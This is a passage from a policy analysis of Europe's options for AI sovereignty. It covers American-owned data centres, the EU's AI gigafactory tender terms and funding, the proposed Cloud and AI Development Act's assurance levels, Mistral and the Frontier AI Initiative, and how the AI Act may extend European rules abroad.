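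He also thinks Washington would find it harder to cut Europe off if several American companies were running models in European data centres. An AI company in conflict with its own government might use its European sites as a refuge, though he considers this unlikely. In the less hopeful story told in *Europe 2031*, American developers privately ask the White House to soften its rationing, but won't do so publicly because they need its goodwill.

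### Why these authors accept American ownership

None of these authors prefers American owners in principle. Juijn told Science|Business that he would ideally like European companies to own all the data centres, but that this is no longer feasible. A European cloud industry would take time to build, and Europe needs computing power in the meantime. According to Negele, European companies aren't building at the necessary scale because they have no business model for it, while American companies already have the customers.

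Negele also distinguishes competitiveness, which is how much value Europe creates, from sovereignty, which is whether somebody else can take that value away by switching off a service. Ownership matters a great deal for competitiveness, but he thinks sovereignty depends more on location, because a European government can physically reach a data centre in Europe whoever owns it.

Frederike Kaltheuner, who advises the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, challenged this in the same discussion with Jahangir. If models become interchangeable, she argued, most of the profit will go to whoever owns the computing power, and Europe would be hosting that business for American owners. Negele agreed that Europe needs its own cloud and AI companies, but he would encourage them through better capital markets, easier hiring and simpler rules rather than requirements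 to buy European. Her objection would still apply until such companies exist, because hosting might protect Europe's access in the meantime but would not keep the profits in Europe.

The group is not entirely clear about who should pay. Negele, who stressed that he was speaking only for himself, said the group does not want to spend public funds or pensions on data centres, and wants more of the private money already going into computing power to go to European sites. But the published recommendation calls for public as well as private capital for data centres, energy and semiconductors together, on a scale that Europe has never attempted in peacetime.

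### Why they put inference first

A shortage of computing power would affect Europeans mainly through inference, because their companies would need to use models every day. Local inference capacity could also serve whichever model was best, including a European or open-weight one, although in an American-owned data centre the owner would normally choose which models to run. Spending money on training a rival model is riskier, because it pays off only if the model is good enough for people to use.

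Juijn and colleagues illustrate that risk with an invented European developer called Helios. Investors give it billions and governments favour it in procurement, but it still falls behind. France eventually pays €15 billion for a 17% stake. When American rationing begins, demand for Helios's models soars, but the company lacks the computing power to serve its new customers. Even a successful European developer would therefore need data centres.

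Grimm adds that European data and copyright law makes training models difficult, while demand for inference keeps growing. OpenAI was already using about half of its computing power for inference in mid-2025. Voice assistants will give companies another reason to run models close to their users.

Training could still take place in Europe. Shamir and Negele would encourage large training runs in regions with plenty of land and steady electricity, such as parts of France and the Nordic countries, and put inference nearer to cities. Juijn would continue to fund ambitious research but doesn't want Europe's access to AI to depend on its success. That research includes world models, which learn how the physical world behaves and could help Europe compete in robotics.

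## The case for publicly backed AI gigafactories

The EU's own programme for adding AI computing power supports up to seven large data centres, called AI gigafactories, by promising to buy part of their computing time. European companies would lead the projects, and public bodies would have a contractual right to use the machines. But the programme is far smaller than the American-funded build-out, and American companies may still become the gigafactories' largest customers.

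### From AI factories to gigafactories

The gigafactories follow the EU's AI factories, publicly funded supercomputing centres where start-ups, small companies and researchers develop and test AI systems. EuroHPC JU, the joint undertaking behind both programmes, reports 19 AI factories in 16 countries and an investment of €2.6 billion. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has the computing power of about 24,000 H100 chips.

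In April 2025 the Commission proposed five sites about four times as large, where developers could train and run frontier models. An informal survey of interest drew 76 proposals for 60 sites, according to Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. In January 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/150 allowed EuroHPC to support gigafactories, and after several delays the call for bids opened on 30 July. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion of private investment, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026).

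By then the plan had grown to seven projects, but four of them could be smaller than originally proposed. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set these terms:

| | Medium projects (Lot 1) | Large projects (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at opening | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
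| Minimum power after expansion | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU money for the first phase, per project | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion, per project | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The EU's share is €5 billion, and member states must at least match it. But only €1 billion of the EU money is in the current budget. The other €4 billion depends on the budget for 2028 to 2034, which EU institutions have not yet agreed on.

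Both deadlines are later than the original one, 12 November. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved it to 3 December after receiving no bids. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since the original deadline was still three weeks away and consortia rarely submit such complicated bids early. On 5 November EuroHPC postponed the deadline for medium projects again. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that some member states needed more time to complete their budget procedures and commit funds.

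Several groups have announced that they intend to bid:

- Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda plan a gigafactory spread over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*.
- The French computer maker Bull and the Czech operator ČRA want to build one in the Czech Republic, as Boero (2026), in *Après la Finlande, le français Bull veut bâtir la première gigafactory IA*, reports.
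- Portugal has offered up to €200 million for computing time at a site in Sines (The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026)).
- A French consortium called AION wants a site of a full gigawatt, according to Dosi (2026), in *Gigafactory IA in Europa*.

Deutsche Telekom and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, have also discussed a joint German bid, according to heise online's *Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Group*. These reports describe plans, and none confirms that a consortium has submitted a bid.

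### How the contract works

National governments commit their money first, by signing a joint procurement agreement with EuroHPC JU that includes a promise to buy computing time. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* lists eighteen countries that have signed, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain but not the Netherlands. The governments have no role in choosing the winners. EuroHPC JU says this keeps the choice fair and prevents it from being attributed to a particular state, which matters under EU state aid rules.

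Companies, investors and public bodies then form a consortium or set up a joint company. They must appoint a coordinator that is based in the EU, is under European control and leads the project in practice. They also name a hosting entity to run the site. The tender defines it by where it is established, with no test of who controls it. Other members may come from any OECD country, so an American cloud company can join a consortium but can't coordinate it.

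EuroHPC and independent experts score the bids, partly on price, and offer contracts to the highest-ranked consortia in each size group. A winner has up to 18 months to install its first chips and pass a technical audit. The EU and the participating states start paying only after that, in instalments over five years at prices fixed in the bid. In return, they receive a guaranteed share of the computing time. About half is a platform for building and training models, and the rest is ready-made AI services for users such as public offices and small firms.

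The EU pays at most 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment, and member states normally match that. The consortium pays for the rest of the equipment, as well as the building and the running costs. To draw the full €5 billion from the EU, the seven consortia would have to spend about €29 billion on equipment. The advertised public money will therefore appear only if private investors provide nearly twice as much.

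The consortium finances and operates the site. Public authorities are its customers rather than its shareholders, although a public body may also join the consortium. A public governance body must approve major changes in a gigafactory's ownership or purpose, as well as access for foreign users who might threaten the EU's security or strategic interests.

The risk of idle chips falls mostly on the consortium, which has to find customers for the capacity that public authorities haven't reserved. If researchers and ministries don't use the reserved share, taxpayers bear that loss. The consortium also has to plan an expansion without knowing whether the EU will fund it. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood compares the scheme to a public subsidy for private enterprise. The AI factories, by contrast, were funded through national supercomputer centres. Lockwood's comparison is fair, but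 the gigafactory contract also protects taxpayers from paying for a site that never opens.

### The Commission's case

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told critics that the programme was about "sovereign compute", not only about adding chips. He argued that European industry wants to process its data under European law without interference from other countries. In ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, calls access to computing power on this scale a strategic necessity.

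The contract partly supports this argument. During a shortage of computing power, a gigafactory would still have to provide the computing time that European authorities had bought. Its operators and core data must be in the EU, which makes an American court order for the data less likely to succeed. Public bodies could run open-weight models there, but the contract can't guarantee them access to a closed model if its developer or the US government withholds it.

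European researchers could also train models on the machines. When a public authority needs a very large training run, the consortium must make its best efforts to provide the necessary chips in a single block, but it does not have to guarantee them, and other customers' work may interfere.

The Commission also expects its purchases to attract private investment, and the plan described in EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) relies on this. A company with a five-year public contract can show lenders some guaranteed income before it has other customers. The European Investment Bank has agreed to advise bidders and may lend to some of them, according to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*. The purchases may have only a modest effect in the first phase, when the EU's guaranteed purchases are €100 million or €200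 million per site, while EuroHPC estimates that a complete gigafactory will cost at least €4 to 5 billion.

### Who would use the machines

The Commission's plan is based on the assumption that European AI has fallen behind mainly because it lacks computing power. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker 2025), a study for the think tank interface and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, argues that the plan neglects demand. The chips for a gigafactory cost billions, so their owners can't afford to leave them idle. Owners usually find enough work for a site in one of two ways.

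In the anchor-customer model, one company commits to most of a site's capacity. Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, for instance, serves OpenAI. In the multi-client model, the operator rents smaller amounts to many users, such as hospitals, car suppliers, universities and start-ups.

Europe has few possible anchor customers of its own. Sieker counted 36 models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, roughly the scale of GPT-4, by October 2025. American developers had trained 28 of them, Chinese developers six and Mistral two. Mistral is already arranging its own computing power. In early 2026 it announced a $1.2 billion data-centre investment in Sweden and raised money for another site near Paris. The Commission's separate Frontier AI Initiative, meant to support European model development, might create another large customer, but a gigafactory consortium can't borrow against that possibility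 yet.

Sieker therefore recommends the multi-client model, but this model would change the programme's purpose. Gigafactories would mostly help companies adapt and run existing models, and probably train few frontier models. They would also compete with neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in AI chips and often charge less. Some neoclouds, including Nebius and Nscale, are European, so being European would not be enough for gigafactories to win customers. Sieker suggests that gigafactories offer software, training and technical support that an ordinary chip rental doesn't include, and perhaps specialise in industries such as carmaking or health.

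The call adopts some of this advice. Public authorities will buy supported services instead of bare chips, and bidders must show evidence of demand, such as letters of intent or signed contracts. Gigafactories and neoclouds also now overlap, since the Nordic-Baltic group includes two AI cloud companies, Nscale and Verda. The two companies could bring existing customers, but taxpayers would then be supporting companies that might have built data centres anyway.

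Christopher Cytera (2026) is less optimistic, warning in *Europe’s Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?*, written for the think tank CEPA, that a subsidised site without enough paying users would become an expensive public customer of American chip and software companies. Techzine notes that European demand for data centres has exceeded supply for five years in a row, so consortia may well find customers. The greater danger may be that they find too few European ones.

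### American customers and American chips

The call allows American cloud companies to be anchor customers. They could keep control of the computing power they rent and the services they sell on it. The gigafactory's sovereignty rules, including the requirement to keep data in the EU, need not apply to those services. Open Future, a European digital-policy think tank, criticises this exception in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), arguing that the companies most able to fill a gigafactory are probably the same ones whose dominance the programme is supposed to reduce. The Commission's own analysis of Europe's data-centre market supports this concern. Builders often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because their contracts offer a quicker return.

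Some European AI companies had asked for stricter limits before the call. KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI association, wanted EuroHPC to reject any consortium in which a non-European cloud giant held a dominant position. The rule on European coordinators meets part of this demand, but it doesn't limit who rents the machines, so a gigafactory with a European coordinator could still earn most of its income from one American company.

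EuroHPC treats this as temporary. Large foreign customers can make a site profitable in its early years, but bidders must present a timetable for adding more European users. Each site must also screen its end users, including those of an American cloud company. However, a timetable doesn't guarantee that European customers will come, and a consortium that depends on one large customer will be reluctant to let it go.

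The chips create another dependence. Eighteen members of the European Parliament asked the Commission how the programme would make Europe less dependent when Nvidia alone would probably supply most of the processors. Regnier declined to address the point directly. According to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, the Commission has since signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. These may spread purchases over more suppliers, but all three companies are American.

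A consortium called ÆTHER plans to use European chips from Axelera and SiPearl, as ServerNews' *Европейские ИИ-гигафабрики ÆTHER получат суверенные чипы Axelera и SiPearl* (2026) reports. The tender encourages European chips in the expansion phase but doesn't require them, and it rewards bidders for using the most advanced processors available, which for now favours American designs.

Cytera doesn't consider importing chips a failure in itself. Like RAND Europe, he wants Europe to make itself indispensable in some parts of the supply chain, and he would use open software so that a gigafactory can change suppliers. This is a reasonable response to the criticism that Europe buys foreign technology, but US export rules could still stop a gigafactory from buying the chips it needs to expand, even if its contract requires European control.

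### Seven sites against one American campus

EuroHPC expects the gigafactories to be in at least seven member states. This helps with funding, because a state's commitment pays for a site on its own territory, and few governments would spend hundreds of millions of euros on one elsewhere. It also spreads the demand for electricity. The disadvantage is that the first and longest stage of training a frontier model usually needs one very large group of closely connected chips. Later training stages and inference are easier to spread over several sites.

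The rules allow a gigafactory to have several sites, but one of them must eventually reach 75,000 H100-equivalents. The Nordic-Baltic group would have to meet this minimum at one of its four locations. Even then, no single site would be nearly as large as the largest American projects.

The American company xAI's first site in Memphis had 100,000 H100-equivalents and 150 megawatts of power, or about 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including servers, networking and cooling. EuroHPC also uses 100,000 H100-equivalents and 150 megawatts as its minimums for a large gigafactory.

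| | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One large gigafactory | 100,000 | 150 megawatts |
| Seven gigafactories of that size | 700,000 | 1.05 gigawatts |
| The seven projects at the call's minimum sizes | 600,000 | 0.93 gigawatts |
| OpenAI's campus in Abilene, as planned | – | 1.2 gigawatts |
| Europe in 2031 with 15% of world capacity | – | about 56 gigawatts |

Seven large gigafactories would therefore use less power than the Abilene campus alone and supply less than 2% of what the 15% target requires. They would still add substantially to the roughly 1.5 gigawatts Europe had at the start of 2026. Newer chips also do more computing per watt. When xAI expanded in Memphis, it fitted 230,000 H100-equivalents into about 200 megawatts. At that rate, a 150-megawatt gigafactory could hold about 170,000.

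Consortia may also build more than the minimum, but the EU won't pay them more than the fixed maximum. AION's planned one-gigawatt site would by itself nearly double the programme's total power. Yet according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*, France plans to contribute €100 million, the same as the first-phase amount for a medium project. Private investors would have to pay for almost all of a site that large.

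The part of the programme that already has EU funding is much smaller. At their minimum opening sizes, the seven sites would have 220,000 H100-equivalents and, by EuroHPC's estimates, use between 120 and 270 megawatts. Nscale's single site for OpenAI in Norway is 230 megawatts. The gigafactories would probably not reach full size before 2029, and even then each large one would only need to match the computing power xAI had in Memphis in 2024 to meet its minimum. This capacity may be enough to guarantee computing time to European researchers and public services, but it would give European governments very little to withhold in a dispute with Washington.

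## The case for European suppliers, procurement rules and open models

A government that can replace its AI supplier has less to fear from losing it. Supporters of this strategy want to create suppliers that Europe could switch to, instead of seeking promises from the American companies it already uses. They would use public purchasing, rules that make switching easier, competition law and open-weight models. The Commission included a cautious version of these ideas in its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA).

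### How governments could shape the market

Frederike Kaltheuner, the AI Now adviser who debated Negele, makes this case in a reply to *Europe 2031*. She accepts that Europe will struggle to beat the leading American developers at large language models, because those companies and the hyperscalers control the talent, capital, data, computing power and sales channels. But she doesn't think Europe must buy access on whatever terms it can get. Even if Europe's access were guaranteed, foreign companies would decide prices, terms of service and safety measures.

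Kaltheuner draws on the researcher Leevi Saari, who has long argued that the hyperscalers run something like a private industrial policy by supporting the companies around them with subsidised computing power and financial guarantees. Amazon, for example, invests in robotics start-ups and gives them credits for its own cloud, so their products end up running there. Kaltheuner argues that European governments should steer the market too, since American companies already do.

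The most direct tool is public procurement. European cloud companies can't justify buying expensive AI chips until they have customers who want to run large open-weight models, and those customers go to the hyperscalers because European clouds lack the chips. A government that commits to buying from a European provider for several years could give it enough predictable income to invest in the chips.

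Portability and interoperability rules make it easier to leave a supplier. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud companies to remove obstacles to switching, so customers can move their work or divide it among several providers. However, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) acknowledges that the Data Act does not create European services for customers to switch to. Kaltheuner also worries that interoperability rules may come too late. AI companies are starting to sell "digital workers" that become part of a customer's daily operations, and the rules will achieve much less if they arrive after customers have reorganised around one supplier.

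Competition enforcement would address bundling. Companies often reach the leading closed models through a particular American cloud, so they end up renting the cloud as well. Cloud companies could also bundle their own models with the software that decides which model handles each request, and customers would then lose an easy way to switch between models. Kaltheuner wants competition authorities to consider treating this as tying, which means making customers take one product to get another.

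In November 2025 the Commission opened three investigations into cloud computing under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", platforms that many businesses depend on to reach their customers. Two concern whether particular cloud providers are gatekeepers, and the third concerns whether the Act can deal with unfair practices in the cloud market. When the Commission proposed CADA seven months later, it had not yet designated any cloud service under the Act.

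Customers could run open-weight models on European clouds. A manufacturer could train one further on its own data, and Europe could also train smaller models from scratch. Mikołaj Barczentewicz of the International Center for Law and Economics strongly opposes excluding foreign providers, but even he concedes in the center's *Build AI, Don't Block Access* that requiring a European location for this kind of work might be only a small burden on users.

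These measures work best together. If governments bought European services without portability rules, they might become dependent on a French or German company instead. That would remove much of the risk from the US government, but they would still struggle to get a better price or product.

### CADA's four assurance levels

CADA focuses on the cloud services that public bodies buy, including those they use to run AI. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set four "assurance levels" for these services. Propp's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) reports the Commission's estimates of how many contracts would fall under each level.

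| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider under foreign control | Allowed | Allowed if it can prevent foreign interference | Only from countries the Commission has approved | Excluded |
| Customer data | In the EU, unless the buyer decides otherwise | In the EU, unless the buyer decides otherwise | In the EU, unless the buyer decides otherwise | Sensitive data always in the EU |
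| Staff | Support from outside the EU allowed, with safeguards | In the EU; citizens if the buyer asks | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
| Foreign software | Allowed | Allowed with code audits and a plan for replacing it | Allowed with code audits and a plan for replacing it | No foreign control over its development |
| Cybersecurity certificate | – | "Substantial" | "Substantial" | "High" |
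| Share of public contracts | about 70% | about 20% | under 10% | about 1%, mainly defence |

Every public body would have to buy at least level 1. The Commission hopes that private customers will come to expect this level too, according to *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, a note by the law firm Eubelius. American companies' European subsidiaries already offer most of what it requires, but one condition could still cause them trouble. A foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country doesn't make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them, and Propp notes that some American laws may require such reports.

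National governments decide which activities need a higher level, and EU institutions do so for their own work. They must regularly assess the risks in defence, policing, justice and border control, and in the sectors that the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity law treats as critical, such as energy, health and transport. The Commission can overrule a government that chooses too low a level.

Auditing organisations then check the services that providers want to sell at levels 2 to 4. They look at payroll records, network diagrams, the addresses of servers and the provider's ownership, including whether a minority shareholder can veto strategic decisions. The EU scheme that would issue the cybersecurity certificates has been stuck since 2020, largely because of an earlier dispute about sovereignty, so providers would have to use national certificates where these exist.

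At level 2, a foreign-controlled provider must show that no foreign government can reach its customers' data, interrupt the service or make it apply foreign sanctions. An American cloud company will find this difficult because it must obey US sanctions law and the CLOUD Act. Europeans grew more worried about sanctions in February 2025, when the United States sanctioned senior officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. Visa, Mastercard, Amazon and other American companies then cut those officials off.

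Level 3 excludes foreign-controlled providers unless the Commission has approved their home country. To be approved, a country must protect personal data adequately and have no laws that could force a provider to interrupt its service. Its cloud market must also be open to European companies, according to Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington's blog. The United States currently meets the data-protection condition, but its sanctions law could disqualify it.

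None of the four levels covers hardware, so even a level 4 service could run on Nvidia chips. Without this exception, hardly any advanced AI service would qualify. But providers remain exposed to American controls on chip exports.

The level 4 rule on software would exclude a closed American model, since its developer controls every update. It is less clear how auditors would treat a Chinese open-weight model adapted by a European company. The company would control its own copy, but the Chinese developer would still decide what goes into the next version. The criteria don't mention model weights, and that omission could matter a great deal to defence ministries looking for an alternative to American models.

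CADA also contains weaker measures to favour European suppliers. When public bodies compare bids for cloud and AI services, they would have to give some credit for contributions to Europe's technology industry. The bill suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, and American companies could earn some of them by doing research or buying components in Europe. Member states would aim to award at least a quarter of their cloud and AI procurement to innovative small and medium-sized companies. The Commission could buy on behalf of several governments at once. The bill would also require that public bodies be encouraged to use open-source software.

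### A hospital buys two AI systems

Suppose a public hospital group wants one AI system to answer visitors' questions about parking and another to summarise patient records. Health is a critical sector under NIS2, so the national government would have to consider whether these activities matter to public order. It would probably leave the parking system at level 1 and might put the patient-record system at level 2 or 3.

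For the parking assistant, the hospital could rent an American model through an American cloud company's European subsidiary, as long as the servers and data stayed in the EU. A European bidder could earn up to 15 points for its contribution to European industry. An American bidder that earned none of those points would still win if it scored at least 16 points more on price and quality.

If the patient records needed level 2, the American company could bid but would have to show that its government couldn't interrupt the service. After the order of June 2026, the company probably couldn't show this for a service built on a model like Claude Fable 5. A service built on downloaded weights would have a much better chance of meeting the requirement.

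At level 3, the hospital would normally have to choose a European cloud company, which could run a Mistral model or another open-weight model on its own servers. The company could also use American software if it had a plan for replacing it, but American developers mostly provide their closed models through their own infrastructure or a hyperscaler's, and level 3 would rule out both. If the US government then stopped exports of frontier models, the hospital's system would keep working. But doctors might get worse summaries every day to protect against an interruption that might never happen.

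The hospital could ask for an exception if no adequate service existed at the required level or if one would cost far too much. A French case suggests how governments might use such exceptions. In 2023 France's data-protection authority and courts accepted that only Microsoft could run the Health Data Hub, a national store of residents' health data. France has since decided to move the hub to a French provider. The 2023 decision would probably have qualified for an exception under CADA, so the law's effect depends heavily on how often governments check whether a European alternative has become good enough.

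### Where the bill stands

CADA still needs the approval of both the Parliament and the Council of member states' governments, which decide as equals, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that in November, members of the Parliament were pushing to cut dependence on foreign cloud providers. The Commission planned for adoption in the last quarter of 2027. Most of the rules would apply a year after the law enters into force, so public bodies would not have to follow them before late 2028.

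Governments broadly agree that Europe needs a stronger technology industry, but they disagree on how far to exclude foreign companies. Before the bill was proposed, France and 25 heads of European cloud companies wanted strict ownership tests, and the company heads also wanted reserved shares of public procurement. The Netherlands and the Nordic and Baltic countries reportedly preferred to reduce particular risks. Industry groups from the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia have asked member states to soften the bill. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that the bill's critics, most of them from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

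### Mistral and the Frontier AI Initiative

Public buyers can choose a European model only if a good one exists, and Mistral is the main candidate. The company publishes the weights of important models, so a ministry can run them without Mistral's servers.

Money is the main constraint, since Mistral raises only a tiny fraction of what OpenAI does. Mistral is building computing capacity in Sweden and near Paris, but outside customers may not get much of it soon. In April 2026 the consultancy SemiAnalysis put Mistral in the lowest category of its ranking of AI clouds, either because it couldn't test Mistral's capacity or because outsiders couldn't rent it. The ranking is therefore not evidence that Mistral runs its machines badly.

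Barczentewicz warns that strict sovereignty rules could hurt European developers. If Mistral could train only on European-owned infrastructure, it would have to train smaller models and fall further behind. CADA as proposed doesn't impose that limit, because it restricts what public bodies buy, not where developers train.

France, Germany and the Commission also planned a public effort, the European Frontier AI Initiative, for launch in early 2026. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* describes it as a non-profit organisation with public and private funders. Its researchers would try to develop more capable and more reliable models, and would hand successful projects over to companies once private investors were ready to fund them. As a non-profit, it could try unusual approaches that commercial developers neglect under pressure to release products. It could also work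 with partners outside the EU, such as Canada, Switzerland and the UK.

The founders promised to make it the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world. The Centre for Future Generations gives no budget figure, so it is unclear whether the money would be enough to train frontier models. The centre wants the initiative to avoid deciding by consensus, protect its research against espionage and move computing power quickly to the most promising projects. These conditions are sensible, but governments that pay for a shared laboratory usually want a say in what it does.

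CADA lists frontier AI among eight "grand challenges" for joint European research, but relies on existing and planned EU programmes to pay for them. Neither the initiative nor this research is likely to produce a replacement for the best American models by the time CADA applies. They could still help Europe keep researchers who know how to train large models. Without such people, a country would struggle even to adapt somebody else's model.

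### The objection that users would pay for weaker tools

In ICLE's *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, Barczentewicz makes the fullest case against levels 3 and 4. He accepts the 15-point preference and the idea of matching protection to risk. But he thinks excluding foreign-controlled providers would leave public bodies with worse technology and less protection than they expect, and would not create a rival to the American companies.

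A European-owned company can still face orders from foreign courts. In 2024 an Ontario court ordered the French company OVHcloud to hand over data about its customers, including data stored in France, because the company had a "virtual presence" in Canada. OVHcloud appealed. The United States could also sanction a European provider directly or forbid its suppliers to deal with it. European ownership does prevent an American parent company from ordering its subsidiary to stop a service. Barczentewicz considers this the best argument for the rule, but he thinks such orders are only a small part of the danger.

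He would instead encrypt data with keys that only the customer holds, so that a provider couldn't hand over readable data, whoever owned the company. This works well for stored files but much less well for AI, because a computer has to decrypt data before a model can process it. Some chips have protected areas for this, but researchers with physical access to the machine have repeatedly broken into them. Whoever runs the data centre has that access, so technical safeguards can't fully replace trust in the operator.

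Barczentewicz would base that trust on whether a provider's home government is likely to use the provider against Europe. He would treat American companies very differently from Chinese or Russian ones, since an American company can fight an order in court and European governments can put pressure on Washington. The June episode partly supports him, because the US government reversed its decision within eighteen days. But European hospitals and companies had no access while their governments pressed Washington, and a level 3 service on downloaded weights would have kept running.

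The cost to users depends on whether they train models or only run them. In SemiAnalysis's ranking of cloud providers, only three based in the EU reached the top three categories. Training a large language model with a provider in the third category costs about 15% more than with one in the second, even at the same price per chip, because of breakdowns and slower setup. For running a model, the difference is less than 1%. Few ministries or hospitals will train large models, so losing the best closed models would be a more serious problem for them. Barczentewicz points out that armed forces and intelligence services may need those models most, and they are also the most likely to fall under level 4.

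He also doubts that reserved contracts would produce better European suppliers. A guaranteed customer helps a company that lacks only customers, but European AI companies also lack advanced chips, grid connections and investors who can finance rapid growth. Engineers might spend their time meeting certification rules instead of improving the product. He cites as a warning the public offices in *Europe 2031* that buy European and then pay ransoms to hackers, but a fictional story can't show that this would happen.

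The reserved market might also grow. European providers would profit from arguing that more work belongs at levels 3 and 4, and the Commission could raise the level a government has chosen. It could also require private companies in critical sectors to do similar risk assessments.

### Whether a rival can appear without assured demand

Kaltheuner answers that European companies will never invest in AI infrastructure if all the demand goes to the hyperscalers. She doesn't want to force public bodies to use poor technology, and she sees procurement as one of several measures that would have to work together. The Commission's experience supports part of her argument, since it found that stricter data-protection rules had led cloud companies to change their contracts and procedures without reducing Europe's dependence on them.

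Her argument is most convincing for ordinary cloud services and for running open-weight models. Barczentewicz himself says that European companies can operate high-quality infrastructure, and that where they trail, the problems are mostly fixable, such as reliability, networking and customer support. Steady income would help with all of these, but much less with frontier models, since public contracts are unlikely to match the tens of billions of dollars that American developers can raise from investors.

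Even for cloud services, CADA might not reserve enough demand. OVHcloud has estimated that it would need 15% of Europe's public-sector procurement protected from foreign competition to reach the necessary scale. OVHcloud would benefit from such protection, so its figure may be too high. But by the Commission's estimates, levels 3 and 4 together cover only about 10% of contracts, which several European companies would have to share. If the Commission approved the United States under level 3, the fully protected share would fall to about 1%.

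Some supporters of European alternatives therefore think the bill is too weak. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), published by Open Future, Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion argue that the bill would more likely preserve the present market than help build an open-source European one. They object that CADA treats dependence on foreign providers as an information-security risk. Under that approach, a government checks whether a particular service is safe enough, but may never consider whether its purchases as a whole help an alternative grow.

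## The case for relying on regulation and market access

The EU can set conditions on AI models that it neither builds nor buys. Under the AI Act, a developer that wants to offer a general-purpose model to the EU's roughly 450 million people must follow European rules, even if its headquarters and data centres are elsewhere. Unlike CADA, the AI Act covers the whole market, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce it against model developers. Supporters see this as Europe's cheapest source of influence, because it relies on American companies wanting to keep their European customers and doesn't require Europe to build gigawatts of data centres or a rival to OpenAI.

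### How a European rule can spread abroad

A company that dislikes an EU rule can leave the market, make a separate version for Europe, or follow the rule everywhere. It will usually follow the rule everywhere if it would lose too many customers by leaving and a separate version would cost more than complying. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Companies rebuilt their systems for storing data and recording consent, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries.

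Bradford sets five conditions for the effect:

- The market is too large for companies to abandon.
- The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- The government wants strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers.
- Companies can't cheaply make a separate version for each market.

The AI Act applies based on where the customer is, so a developer can't escape it by moving its offices. The case is weaker on expertise. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, but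 most of them have other jobs.

Researchers disagree about whether developers can cheaply make separate versions for different markets. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes both positions. Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full documentation, since the expensive work of building the model is already done. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so adapting them for each market would cost too much.

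Developers can follow some European rules in Europe alone. They can publish a document only there, or run a stricter filter for users there. But they can't protect a model's weights from theft only for Europeans, and they gain little by repeating a dangerous-capability test to a lower standard for Americans. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for security and testing, and weakest for disclosure.

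### What the AI Act requires of model developers

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Open-weight developers can skip some of the documentation if their models don't pose a "systemic risk".

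The Act places heavier duties on developers of models that do pose a systemic risk. They must assess and reduce risks such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. They must also report serious incidents and secure the model. The Act presumes a systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In Sieker's count, Mistral was the only European developer above that level, so these duties fall almost entirely on foreign companies. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

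The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its signatories promise to state in advance which risks they would accept, and to send the AI Office a safety report on each new model.

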